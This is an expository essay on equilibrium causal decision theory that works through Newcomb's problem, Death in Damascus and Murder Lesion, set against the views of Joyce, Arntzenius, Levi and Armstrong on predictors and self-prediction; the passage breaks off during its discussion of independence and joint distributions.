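# Predictors and equilibrium causal decision theory: does updating on one's own choice probabilities capture acausal dependence?

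## Choosing when someone has predicted your choice

Equilibrium causal decision theory refines causal decision theory to handle problems in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and the prediction affects the agent's payoff. An agent who follows the theory treats its own inclinations as evidence about the prediction, updates its beliefs about the prediction to match, and repeats this until its beliefs settle. In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) argued that this procedure lets the agent take a non-causal connection into account, "but only in a narrow way". Whether he was right depends on what the predictor knows and what the agent may hold fixed while weighing its options.

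### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice with a table. Each row is an *act*, one of the agent's options, and each column is a *state*, one of the ways the world might be. Exactly one state is actual, but the agent doesn't know which, so it assigns each state a probability, its degree of confidence that the state is actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its column. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

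That leaves open which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. The probabilities have to reflect the act's effects on the world. The two leading theories differ on whether they should also reflect the evidence the act provides about things it doesn't affect.

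Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. In symbols, with *a* for the act, *s* for a state and *u* for utility:

EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act, and Σₛ means "add up over all the states". Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, with everything the agent cannot influence held fixed:

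CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

The result is the act's *causal expected utility*. Khan (2023) sets out the formulas in this matching form in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. They differ only in the term for the probability of a state, which can vary with the act under EDT but not under CDT.

The CDT formula avoids the student's mistake if one chooses the states carefully. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sums over the philosopher David Lewis's "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't" is part of such a hypothesis. Studying doesn't affect whether it is true, so the student can hold its probability fixed while he compares his options, and studying comes out ahead if he thinks it likely enough.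 The problems below don't require dependency hypotheses, because the only relevant state is a guess that someone has already made.

An old example about smoking shows how the single term changes the verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose for illustration that the agent gives itself a 60% chance of cancer if it turns out to smoke, 20% if it turns out to abstain, and 40% overall because it thinks the two equally likely.

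- EDT: smoking scores 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 401,000, and abstaining scores 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000.
- CDT: smoking scores 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 601,000, and abstaining scores 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000.

Both calculations use the same utilities. EDT recommends abstaining because abstaining would be evidence that the agent doesn't have the lesion. CDT recommends smoking because abstaining has no effect on whether the agent has it.

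The two verdicts differ because there can be correlation without causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though neither toss affects the other. In the smoking case, the lesion is a common cause of both the habit and the disease. Causal decision theorists think it is plainly a mistake to give up a pleasure for the sake of favourable evidence.

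Some evidentialists agree that the agent should smoke and deny that EDT recommends otherwise. Khan traces the idea to Ellery Eells, who argued that a lesion could affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If so, an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the lesion that its choice could provide, so P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two formulas agree. How well this works in general is controversial, but knowing one's own inclinations can clearly provide some of the evidence that the act would otherwise provide. How much it provides matters a good deal when the correlation comes from a predictor.

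### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

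| | Guess: opaque box only | Guess: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Under EDT, taking one box scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both scores 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Under CDT, the agent uses the same probability *q* that the million is there to evaluate both acts. Taking one box then scores 1,000,000*q* and taking both scores 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so the CDT agent takes both, whatever *q* is. Taking both boxes *dominates* taking one, meaning that it pays more whether or not the million is there.

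People who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both usually leave with $1,000, which critics of CDT count heavily against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard reply, which is that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrationality, and that the person with the million would have had another thousand by taking both. Neither side has persuaded the other. But CDT's answer is at least stable in this problem. As the agent becomes sure that it will take both boxes, it also becomes sure that the opaque one is empty, and taking both is still better by exactly $1,000.

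In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus case (1978), a man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus the day before, because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a man dies only if the book lists the city he is in.

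The payoffs from here on come from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Surviving adds 1,000 to the agent's payoff, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Death waits where it predicted the agent would be, and its predictions are never wrong.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

EDT straightforwardly recommends staying in Damascus. Death will be in whichever city the agent chooses, so the agent dies either way. Staying has a payoff of 0, while fleeing to Aleppo has a payoff of −1 because the agent also pays the fare.

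Let *y* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, staying scores 1,000*y*, and fleeing scores 1,000(1 − *y*) − 1, which is 999 − 1,000*y*. The two are equal at *y* = 0.4995; below that figure the agent should flee, and above it the agent should stay, so neither act dominates. The agent's best evidence about *y* is its own intention, and choosing either act is evidence that the other would have been better. If the agent becomes sure that it will stay, it is sure that Death is in Damascus, so *y* is 0 and fleeing beats staying by 999 to 0. It therefore changes its mind. Once it is sure that it will flee, *y* is 1 and staying beats fleeing by 1,000 to −1.

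Philosophers call an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best after the agent takes into account having chosen it. Under CDT, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but neither act in Death in Damascus is. Schwarz argues in *Dicing with death* that, in a close variant of Death in Damascus, someone who obeys CDT can't rationally resolve either to stay or to go.

On Khan's account, Gibbard and Harper thought indecision was the correct result here, since neither choice is ratifiable. Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive, because a theory that gives no answer to some problems is not a general theory of rational action. Their complaint seems fair. Although the man will die wherever he goes, he still has to be somewhere tomorrow, and one of his two options costs money.

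### What the predictor knows

The choice causes neither the guess nor the lesion, since both came first. Yet many people feel that the guess is not like the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both compute the same sum, they will show the same answer. If we suppose that the sum had come out differently, we should suppose that both would have shown the different answer. But if two calculators merely happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

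The calculators are meant to illustrate *acausal dependence*, a connection in which something the choice does not cause would still differ if the agent chose differently. Decision theorists disagree about whether such dependence exists and whether a rational agent should care about it. A strict causal decision theorist will say that the guess is already in the book, that the same guess would have been there whatever the agent did, and that anyone who says it would "differ" is mistaking good evidence for influence.

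Someone who accepts acausal dependence must still say what the predictor's guess depends on. This is easy to overlook when the agent is certain what it will do, but in Death in Damascus the CDT agent can't stay certain of either act. Suppose its *choice probabilities*, the probabilities it assigns to its own possible acts while deliberating, are 70% for staying and 30% for fleeing, and that these are also the real chances of its doing each. The agent could then be facing either of two quite different predictors.

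An *outcome predictor* correctly guesses the act the agent performs, even when the agent decides by a random draw such as a coin toss. Death, in the story, is an outcome predictor. A *distribution predictor* knows the agent's choice probabilities but not which act will result, and it draws its own guess independently with the same probabilities. The name comes from Armstrong's earlier post, *Statistical Death in Damascus* (2017), in which Death has a less capable assistant who predicts this way. Armstrong soon withdrew the post because of an error in its equilibrium calculation, but the definition doesn't depend on that calculation.

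*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) generalises the idea with a "dependence function", which takes the agent's probabilities as input and returns the probabilities with which other parts of the environment will act. A distribution predictor is the simplest case, where the output equals the input.

To see how the predictors differ one needs the *joint distribution*, the probability of every combination of act and guess:

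| | Outcome predictor | Distribution predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays, Death in Damascus | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Agent stays, Death in Aleppo | 0 | 0.21 |
| Agent flees, Death in Damascus | 0 | 0.21 |
| Agent flees, Death in Aleppo | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the agent survives | 0 | 0.42 |

Both predictors are in Aleppo with probability 0.30, so an agent that considered only how likely Death is to be in Aleppo could not tell them apart. Yet the outcome predictor is certain to kill the agent, while the distribution predictor will miss it 42% of the time. With the payoffs above, the agent's expected payoff is −0.30 against the outcome predictor and 419.70 against the distribution predictor.

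Eells's idea about self-knowledge applies to the distribution predictor. Once the agent knows that its choice probabilities are 70 and 30 percent, leaving for Aleppo gives it no further evidence about where Death is, so the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.30 whether or not the agent goes. Against an outcome predictor, leaving is decisive evidence, and the probability jumps from 0.30 to 1. However much the agent reflects on its leanings, the act still provides this further evidence, because the leanings don't settle what the agent will do and the predictor's guess matches what it actually does.

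When the agent is certain, with choice probabilities of 100% and 0%, a distribution predictor is always right too, so the two kinds of predictor coincide. An impressive track record may therefore not show which kind one is facing. If every agent has a 99.5% probability of choosing one option or the other, a distribution predictor will be right about 99% of the time (0.995² + 0.005² ≈ 0.99), as often as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Its record with agents who are still undecided could distinguish the two.

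Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein defend a rival theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever anyone, including the predictor, computes that function. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and stays in Damascus.

Joyce and other causal decision theorists prefer a smaller change, in which the agent keeps the CDT formula but first updates its beliefs about the prediction in light of its own choice probabilities. Does this update fully account for the predictor, or only for part of what the predictor does?

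## How equilibrium CDT revises its beliefs about the predictor

Joyce set out the procedure in 2012 in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*. He regards it as ordinary CDT, correctly applied, and builds it from two principles.

The principle he calls *Current Evaluation* requires an agent to rate its acts at any moment by their causal expected utility, using the probabilities it has at that moment. *Full Information* allows the agent to act on those ratings only if they rest on beliefs that take in all the evidence that is freely available to it and relevant to what its acts are likely to cause.

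Blackjack shows how an agent can satisfy one principle and violate the other. A player who holds 16 and hasn't looked at the dealer's face-up card can still estimate whether to take another card by averaging over the cards the dealer might have. That estimate may be exactly right given the player's beliefs, but acting on it would be foolish. A player with 16 should usually take another card against a ten and stand against a six, and looking at the dealer's card has no downside.

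When someone has predicted the agent's choice, the agent's own inclination is evidence, like the dealer's card. Suppose the agent rates its acts and finds itself leaning towards one of them. It has learned something about itself without having to investigate and, if the predictor is reliable, something about the prediction too. Under Full Information, the agent may not act on the old ratings until it has taken this into account. But the new ratings may change its inclination, which gives it further evidence.

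### The loop

To model the repeated revision, Joyce borrows the *deliberation dynamics* of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who treats deliberation as a series of changes in belief. One round goes like this:

1. The agent computes the causal expected utility of each act from its current probabilities for the states.
2. It averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability that it will perform the act. Skyrms calls this average the *status quo*. It is what the agent currently expects to get from the problem as a whole.
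3. It raises its probability of performing the acts that beat the status quo, at the expense of the others.
4. It revises its probabilities for the states to fit, and goes back to step 1.

The loop stops when no act has higher expected utility than the status quo. At that point, every act the agent still thinks it might perform has the same expected utility. Skyrms leaves open how much the agent should adjust its choice probabilities in each round.

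Step 4 needs a rule that links acts to states, and the usual one is

P(s) = Σₐ P(a) · P(s | a)

The probability of a state is the sum, over the acts, of each act's probability times the probability of the state given that act. This equation is a theorem of probability theory, but an agent who updates with it also assumes that the conditional probabilities P(s | a) stay fixed while the choice probabilities P(a) change. Updating this way is called Jeffrey conditioning. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls it the most natural rule but doesn't insist on it.

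EDT uses these conditional probabilities to rate acts, but in equilibrium CDT the agent uses them only to revise its beliefs. When it returns to step 1, it rates every act with the same P(s), as CDT requires.

### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan published Murder Lesion in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. In Joyce's version, shooting is worth −30 to Mary if she has the lesion and 10 if she doesn't, and refraining is worth 0 either way. She initially thinks there is a 20% chance she has the lesion.

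Shooting then scores 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, better than 0, so a CDT agent who stopped here would shoot. Egan and the people he consulted found that plainly irrational, since Mary has good reason to think she will miss if she decides to shoot.

Joyce agrees that Mary shouldn't act on this rating, although it is the right one for her initial beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people who shoot have the lesion and 10% of people who refrain have it. Her initial 20% probability of having the lesion is then consistent with a 20% chance of shooting, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Shooting scores higher than the status quo, which scores 0.4, so she leans further towards shooting. When her probability of shooting reaches 26%, her probability of having the lesion is 23% and shooting scores only 0.8. At 30%, the probability of the lesion is 25%, and shooting scores 0.25 × (−30)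 + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as refraining. If she overshoots to 40%, shooting scores −2 and she leans back towards refraining.

The payoffs alone determine the 25%, and the conditional probabilities affect only Mary's probability of shooting at equilibrium. If 80% of shooters had the lesion instead of 60%, that probability would be about 21% instead of 30%, but her probability of having the lesion would still be 25%.

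At equilibrium, Joyce permits Mary either to shoot or to refrain, whereas Egan wanted a theory that forbids her to shoot. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, reports Joyce's suggestion that framing and loss aversion may explain the intuition that she mustn't. Many people do refuse gambles with a one-in-four chance of losing 30 and a three-in-four chance of winning 10, even though the expected value is zero.

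Armendt thinks that Egan and his informants stopped after one step of reasoning. They saw that if Mary prefers to shoot, she probably has the lesion and should therefore refrain. But if she now expects to refrain, she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt sees no reason to stop after the first step rather than the second. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks refraining is the only rational option, but it does less to remove the unease about letting her shoot. With the illustrative figures, someone who is certain that she will shoot should think it 60% likely that she has the lesion, and shooting then scores −14.

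### Death in Damascus from start to finish

The same loop gives equilibrium CDT's answer to Death in Damascus. As before, staying scores 1,000*y* and fleeing scores 999 − 1,000*y*, where *y* is the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Let *x* be the probability that the agent will flee. The link rule gives

*y* = *x* · P(Death in Aleppo | flee) + (1 − *x*) · P(Death in Aleppo | stay)

Death's predictions are never wrong, so the conditional probabilities are 1 and 0, and *y* = *x*.

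Suppose the agent starts with a 0.2 probability of fleeing. It then thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing looks much better than staying. How fast it changes its mind depends on the rule for step 3. A convenient rule is to subtract the score for staying from the score for fleeing, divide the difference by 4,000 and add the result to *x*.

| Round | P(flee), which equals P(Death in Aleppo) | Score for staying | Score for fleeing | Status quo |
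|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 200.0 | 799.0 | 319.8 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 349.8 | 649.3 | 454.5 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 424.6 | 574.4 | 488.2 |
| 3 | 0.462 | 462.1 | 536.9 | 496.7 |
| Limit | 0.4995 | 499.5 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.4995, where the two acts tie and the agent has no reason to shift further toward either. Both scores are calculated as if the agent had a roughly even chance of surviving, although Death always finds the agent in the story.

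Whether the agent settles can depend on the size of its steps. If it divides by 1,000 instead of 4,000, it moves from 0.2 to 0.799 in the first round, returns to 0.2 in the second, and alternates between the two forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate rounds may oscillate like this, but that the agent is sure to settle if its adjustments shrink suitably over time. With continuous adjustment, it can't oscillate in this problem.

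Armstrong reaches 999/2000 by calculus, in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*. The agent's expected payoff is

1,000(*x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*) − *x*

If we hold *y* fixed, this changes with *x* at a rate of 999 − 2,000*y*, which is the score for fleeing minus the score for staying. Setting the rate to zero is therefore the same as requiring the two acts to tie. This gives *y* = 999/2000, and *x* has the same value because Death is a perfect predictor.

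The order of the two steps matters. In his withdrawn post, Armstrong set *x* equal to *y* before differentiating and got 1999/4000, or 0.49975. At that value, staying scores 499.75 and fleeing scores 499.25, so the agent still has a reason to lean towards staying and isn't at equilibrium.

Making Death less reliable changes the agent's final probability of fleeing but not its final belief about where Death is. If Death is right 60% of the time, whichever city the agent chooses, then *y* = 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*). The acts still tie at *y* = 0.4995, which the agent reaches when its probability of fleeing is 0.4975. The agent can be sure that it will stay, and still think staying at least as good as fleeing, only if Death is right at most 50.05% of the time.

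With a distribution predictor, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is *x* whether the agent stays or flees. Both conditional probabilities therefore change with *x*, so Jeffrey conditioning, which holds them fixed, is the wrong rule. But *y* still equals *x*, so the agent again settles at *x* = 999/2000.

### What the agent may do at equilibrium

For Joyce, 999/2000 is the agent's credence that it will flee, once it has taken all the free evidence into account. He doesn't mean that the agent should flee with a probability of 49.95%, perhaps by spinning a marked wheel. In that state staying and fleeing have the same causal expected utility, so CDT permits both. On Armendt's account of Joyce's view, the theory's only advice is to "pick", which means to break the tie somehow, and an agent that picks either option has fully followed the theory.

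*Dicing with death* reaches a similar conclusion about its own close variant, where the only equilibrium seems to be being exactly undecided between the two cities. Khan extends Simon Huttegger's version of deliberative decision theory to Death in Damascus and also finds no resolute answer.

The equilibrium is stable only if the agent cannot foresee how it will break the tie. Suppose it knows that it always settles ties in favour of the first option on the list, and that staying is first. This evidence is relevant and freely available. It makes the agent sure that it will stay, and therefore sure that Death is in Damascus, so the acts no longer tie. Armendt says that the connection between the agent's equilibrium beliefs and the option it takes raises interesting questions, but he leaves them for another occasion.

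Armendt also doubts that an agent has to reach equilibrium. On the view he prefers, which he calls unadorned CDT, Current Evaluation is enough. An agent that stops deliberating with a 0.2 probability of fleeing should flee, and one that stops with a 0.6 probability should stay, because each act is best by the agent's beliefs when it stops. He points out that Full Information applies only to free evidence, while deliberation takes time and attention that the agent could use for other things. The equilibrium may also be very hard to find in complicated problems. He advises anyone who can see that a problem has this structure to skip the calculation and just pick.

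Armendt is surely right about agents for whom more thinking isn't worth the time or effort. But the man in Damascus has all evening to think, and his life is at stake. The drawback of plain CDT for him is that the city it recommends depends on when he happens to stop thinking. Joyce's version avoids this by requiring him to keep deliberating until the acts tie in expected utility.

### Arntzenius and regret

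Frank Arntzenius reached much the same equilibrium a few years before Joyce, for a different reason. He starts from the maxim that if someone can tell in advance that she will regret a choice, she isn't rational in making it. He names it after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing.

Arntzenius makes part of this precise in Weak Desire Reflection, the principle that merely gaining evidence should not change an option's desirability in a direction the agent can predict. To defend it, he imagines a friend who shares your utilities and initial beliefs, has since learned more, and can tell you what to do but not why. You should surely take the friend's advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend, so you should defer to her too.

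EDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. It favours taking one box, yet the agent knows that if she could see inside the boxes, she would rate taking both $1,000 higher, whatever she saw. CDT passes because it already rates taking both $1,000 higher.

CDT has trouble with another of Egan's cases. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing scores 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of the people who would press are psychopaths and that none of the others are. Pressing therefore scores 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89 if he becomes sure that he will press, and 10 if he becomes sure that he won't, so he will regret either decision as soon as he has made it.

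Arntzenius's remedy is to require that deliberation end in equilibrium. Pressing and not pressing tie when Johnny's probability of being a psychopath is 1/11, which takes a 10/99 probability of pressing. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but with those figures pressing still scores 1, so Johnny would not yet have settled.)

At least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the update rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in its input make only small changes in its output. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a suitable space to itself maps some point to itself. There can be more than one equilibrium. If Death were a perfect predictor who always went to the *other* city, an agent sure it would stay would be content to stay and collect 1,000, and an agent sure it would flee would be content to flee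 and collect 999. An agent that started with a 0.6 probability of fleeing would drift towards fleeing, the worse equilibrium. Arntzenius therefore adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats.

Arntzenius also has an unusual idea of what a decision is. Game theorists allow "mixed decisions", in which an agent performs each of several acts with a certain probability. He is inclined to think that making one just is having certain probabilities for one's own acts when deliberation ends. His theory therefore evaluates those probabilities as rational or irrational, but not the acts themselves, a result he admits is "odd, to say the least".

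Joyce parts from him on three points:

- Arntzenius makes equilibrium a requirement of its own. Joyce derives it from Full Information, so it binds an agent only while further evidence is free.
- Arntzenius evaluates the agent's final beliefs. Joyce evaluates its acts, and at equilibrium he permits each of the tied acts outright.
- Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a decision. Joyce holds that an agent can rationally do something that it knows it will regret.

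Joyce's argument about regret seems stronger than Arntzenius's. Whichever city the man chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other, so anticipating regret doesn't help him choose. Arntzenius avoids the regret only by stopping before Johnny acts. Johnny's final beliefs give him nothing to regret, but he must still either press the button or leave it alone, and when he sees which he is doing, he will wish he were doing the opposite.

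Joyce's account also faces a difficulty. Suppose Mary has picked shooting but hasn't yet pulled the trigger. Her resolve is now readily available evidence that she has the lesion. If Full Information requires her to take it into account, she must revise her beliefs and deliberate again, and it is hard to see how she could ever act. The best reply is probably that a pick ends deliberation. The evidence it provides wasn't available when she made it, and if she can still reconsider, she hasn't really picked.

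### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

The loop can't run unless the agent has probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent shouldn't have any. Philosophers call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Levi's argument concerns bets, and Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends it against critics. Suppose someone choosing between tea and coffee prefers tea, and a friend offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses tea. At any price below $10 she can buy the bet, choose the tea she wanted anyway and keep the difference, so her fair price is the full $10. If her probability for an event is the price she would pay for each dollar of the prize, then her probability of choosing tea is 1. But Levi holds that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, and someone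 who is certain she will choose tea can't regard coffee as one. The only options left to her are the ones she already prefers, so a theory of choice has none to rule out.

Levi concedes that one can coherently have probabilities for one's own acts, but he and Spohn think these probabilities are of no use in deliberation.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) rejects the argument. He points out that being prepared to buy the bet and choose tea doesn't mean being prepared to buy the bet considered on its own. Someone with any doubt about what she will choose might well hesitate to buy it. Levi replies that if she controls both the bet and the drink, she has no room for doubt, and if she controls only the bet, she isn't deliberating about the drink.

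The betting argument has less force at equilibrium. Levi accepts that when two options tie, the tie doesn't determine what someone should pay for a bet on either of them, and an agent that has reached equilibrium at 999/2000 faces such a tie. His argument does apply earlier in the loop. At the start of the run above, the agent strictly prefers fleeing but gives it a probability of only 0.2, when Levi's argument implies it should be 1.

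Joyce answered Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), ten years before his own paper on instability. He denies that CDT forces agents to predict their own acts, since its formula contains probabilities for states but none for acts. He also thinks Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, which seems right in the tea example. The bet is worth $10 to her because she can make it pay, so the price reflects her control over the outcome, not how confident she was before the offer. Joyce adds that any plausible account of human agency must allow agents to form beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate, even though those beliefs play no part in justifying the acts.

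The dispute has continued since. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebuts many of the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for the probabilities it would rule out. Vavova admires the rebuttals but thinks they don't fully answer the original worry. Liu and Price consider the disagreement between Joyce and Levi largely verbal, because the two use words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently. Joyce accepts the thesis on the reading Liu and Price consider most plausible.

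Deciding is different from predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a chip in her brain that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts. They tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts that she will go. Her belief that she will go rests on evidence. If she had decided to go, it would have rested on her reasons for walking. The choice probabilities in the loop combine the two. They respond to the agent's reasons, since an act becomes more probable when it looks better, and the agent then treats them as evidence about the predictor. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that one belief can play both roles because an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to it are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that the agent can create its own evidence about what it will do.

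Spohn's charge of uselessness applies better to choosing a drink than to Death in Damascus. Nothing that matters to the tea drinker depends on how likely she is to choose tea. But the man in Damascus needs to know where Death is, and his own inclination is his best evidence.

The man also can't easily do without a probability that he will flee to Aleppo. The CDT formula requires him to have a probability that Death is in Aleppo, and he believes that Death will be there if he flees and won't be if he stays. By the link rule, these two probabilities must be equal, even if he has never thought about how likely he is to flee. So although Joyce is right that the formula doesn't mention the agent's own acts, in this problem his other beliefs determine their probabilities. If Levi is right that the man should have no probability of fleeing, he can't have one for Death's being in Aleppo either, and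 CDT can't evaluate either city.

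## Correlated in belief, independent in evaluation: is this consistent?

Armstrong objects that equilibrium CDT makes the chance of fleeing equal to the chance that Death is in Aleppo, yet treats the two events as independent. Two events can be equally likely and independent, as when two fair coins each land heads. But Death is never wrong, so if there is a 49.95% chance that the agent will flee, there is also a 49.95% chance that it will flee and meet Death in Aleppo. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be only about 25%. An undecided agent would therefore contradict itself if it believed both that Death is infallible and that its own choice is independent of where Death is. Does equilibrium CDT commit it to both beliefs?

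### Two tables with the same totals

At equilibrium, the agent's probability of fleeing is 0.4995, and so is its probability that Death is in Aleppo. Since Death always matches the agent's choice, its probabilities for the four combinations have to be these:

| Belief table | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | 0.5005 | 0 | 0.5005 |
| Agent flees | 0 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
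| Total | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 1 |

Armstrong's formula for the expected payoff, 1,000(*x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*) − *x*, implies different probabilities. It multiplies *x*, the chance that the agent flees, by 1 − *y*, the chance that Death is in Damascus, and uses the result as the chance of both. That is correct only for independent events. If we fill in all four cells by multiplying in this way, we get:

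| Product table | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | 0.2505 | 0.2500 | 0.5005 |
| Agent flees | 0.2500 | 0.2495 | 0.4995 |
| Total | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 1 |

The two tables have the same totals but very different expected payoffs. In the belief table, the agent never survives and pays the fare with probability 0.4995, so its expected payoff is −0.4995. In the product table, it survives with probability 0.4999995, which is worth 499.9995, and subtracting the same expected fare leaves 499.5.

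The totals hardly constrain the agent's prospects. If Death tried to *avoid* the agent, the totals could be the same while the agent survived 99.9% of the time, with an expected payoff of about 998.5.

Newcomb's problem doesn't reveal this gap because its payoff is the sum of the million, which depends only on the prediction, and the extra thousand, which depends only on the act. The expected payoff therefore depends only on the separate probabilities of each prediction and each act. If an agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $500,500 whether one uses the true joint distribution or treats the act and prediction as independent. In Death in Damascus, the payoff depends on whether the agent's city matches the predicted one, which those separate probabilities don't determine.

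### A proof that prediction rules out independence

No coherent agent could hold the product table as its belief about Death. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, prove a general result of this kind for Newcomb's problem. Let α be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the agent performs, and let *z* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes. The joint distribution is then:

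| | Guess: both boxes | Guess: opaque box only |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | α*z* | (1 − α)*z* |
| Take the opaque box only | (1 − α)(1 − *z*) | α(1 − *z*) |

If the act is independent of the guess, the odds of taking both boxes must be the same in each column. Multiplying out, this requires

α² · *z*(1 − *z*) = (1 − α)² · *z*(1 − *z*)

Independence requires that *z* be 0 or 1, or that α be exactly ½. If a predictor does better than chance, independence is therefore possible only if the agent is certain what it will do. Death has an α of 1, and the agent at equilibrium is about as uncertain as it could be, so independence fails in this case.

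Wolpert and Benford think this resolves Newcomb's paradox. They start from two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

P(act, guess) = P(guess | act) · P(act)

P(act, guess) = P(act | guess) · P(guess)

Both equations hold for every joint distribution (leaving aside events of probability zero), so the two factorings are mathematically compatible. The conflict is over what Wolpert and Benford's two imagined reasoners, Fearful and Realist, each think they control. Fearful sets P(act), while the predictor sets P(guess | act) and makes it accurate, so Fearful does best by taking one box. Realist can set P(act | guess) to any value that is the same for both guesses, while the predictor sets P(guess), so Realist does best by taking both boxes. The proof shows that the agent can't have Realist's freedom while the predictor has the accuracy that Fearful assumes. Wolpert and Benford conclude that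 Newcomb's problem isn't properly posed until someone specifies which game the agent is playing, and that each game has a unique correct answer.

This would prove Armstrong's charge if Realist were a causal decision theorist, but CDT doesn't require Realist's assumption. Causal decision theorists claim that the act has no *influence* on the guess, and Wolpert and Benford turn this into the claim that the two have no *correlation*. These claims differ, as the smoking lesion case shows, because smoking there is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it.

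Wolpert and Benford count the absence of causation, which they regard as a controversial concept, as an advantage of their analysis. They also point out that the analysis stays the same if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the agent has chosen, perhaps by watching. This looks more like a weakness. If the predictor filled the opaque box after watching the agent choose, a causal decision theorist would take that box alone, since doing so would cause the million to be there. An analysis that treats this as the same problem as Newcomb's leaves out whether her choice affects the contents of the box, which is what her decision depends on.

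### Where the independence comes in

Joyce's agent holds the belief table, not the product table. It updates by Jeffrey conditioning, which keeps fixed the probability of each state given each act. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) cites Joyce's paper as an example of such deliberation. The conditional probabilities are 1 and 0 both at the start and at equilibrium, so the agent remains certain that Death will be in Aleppo if it flees and in Damascus if it stays.

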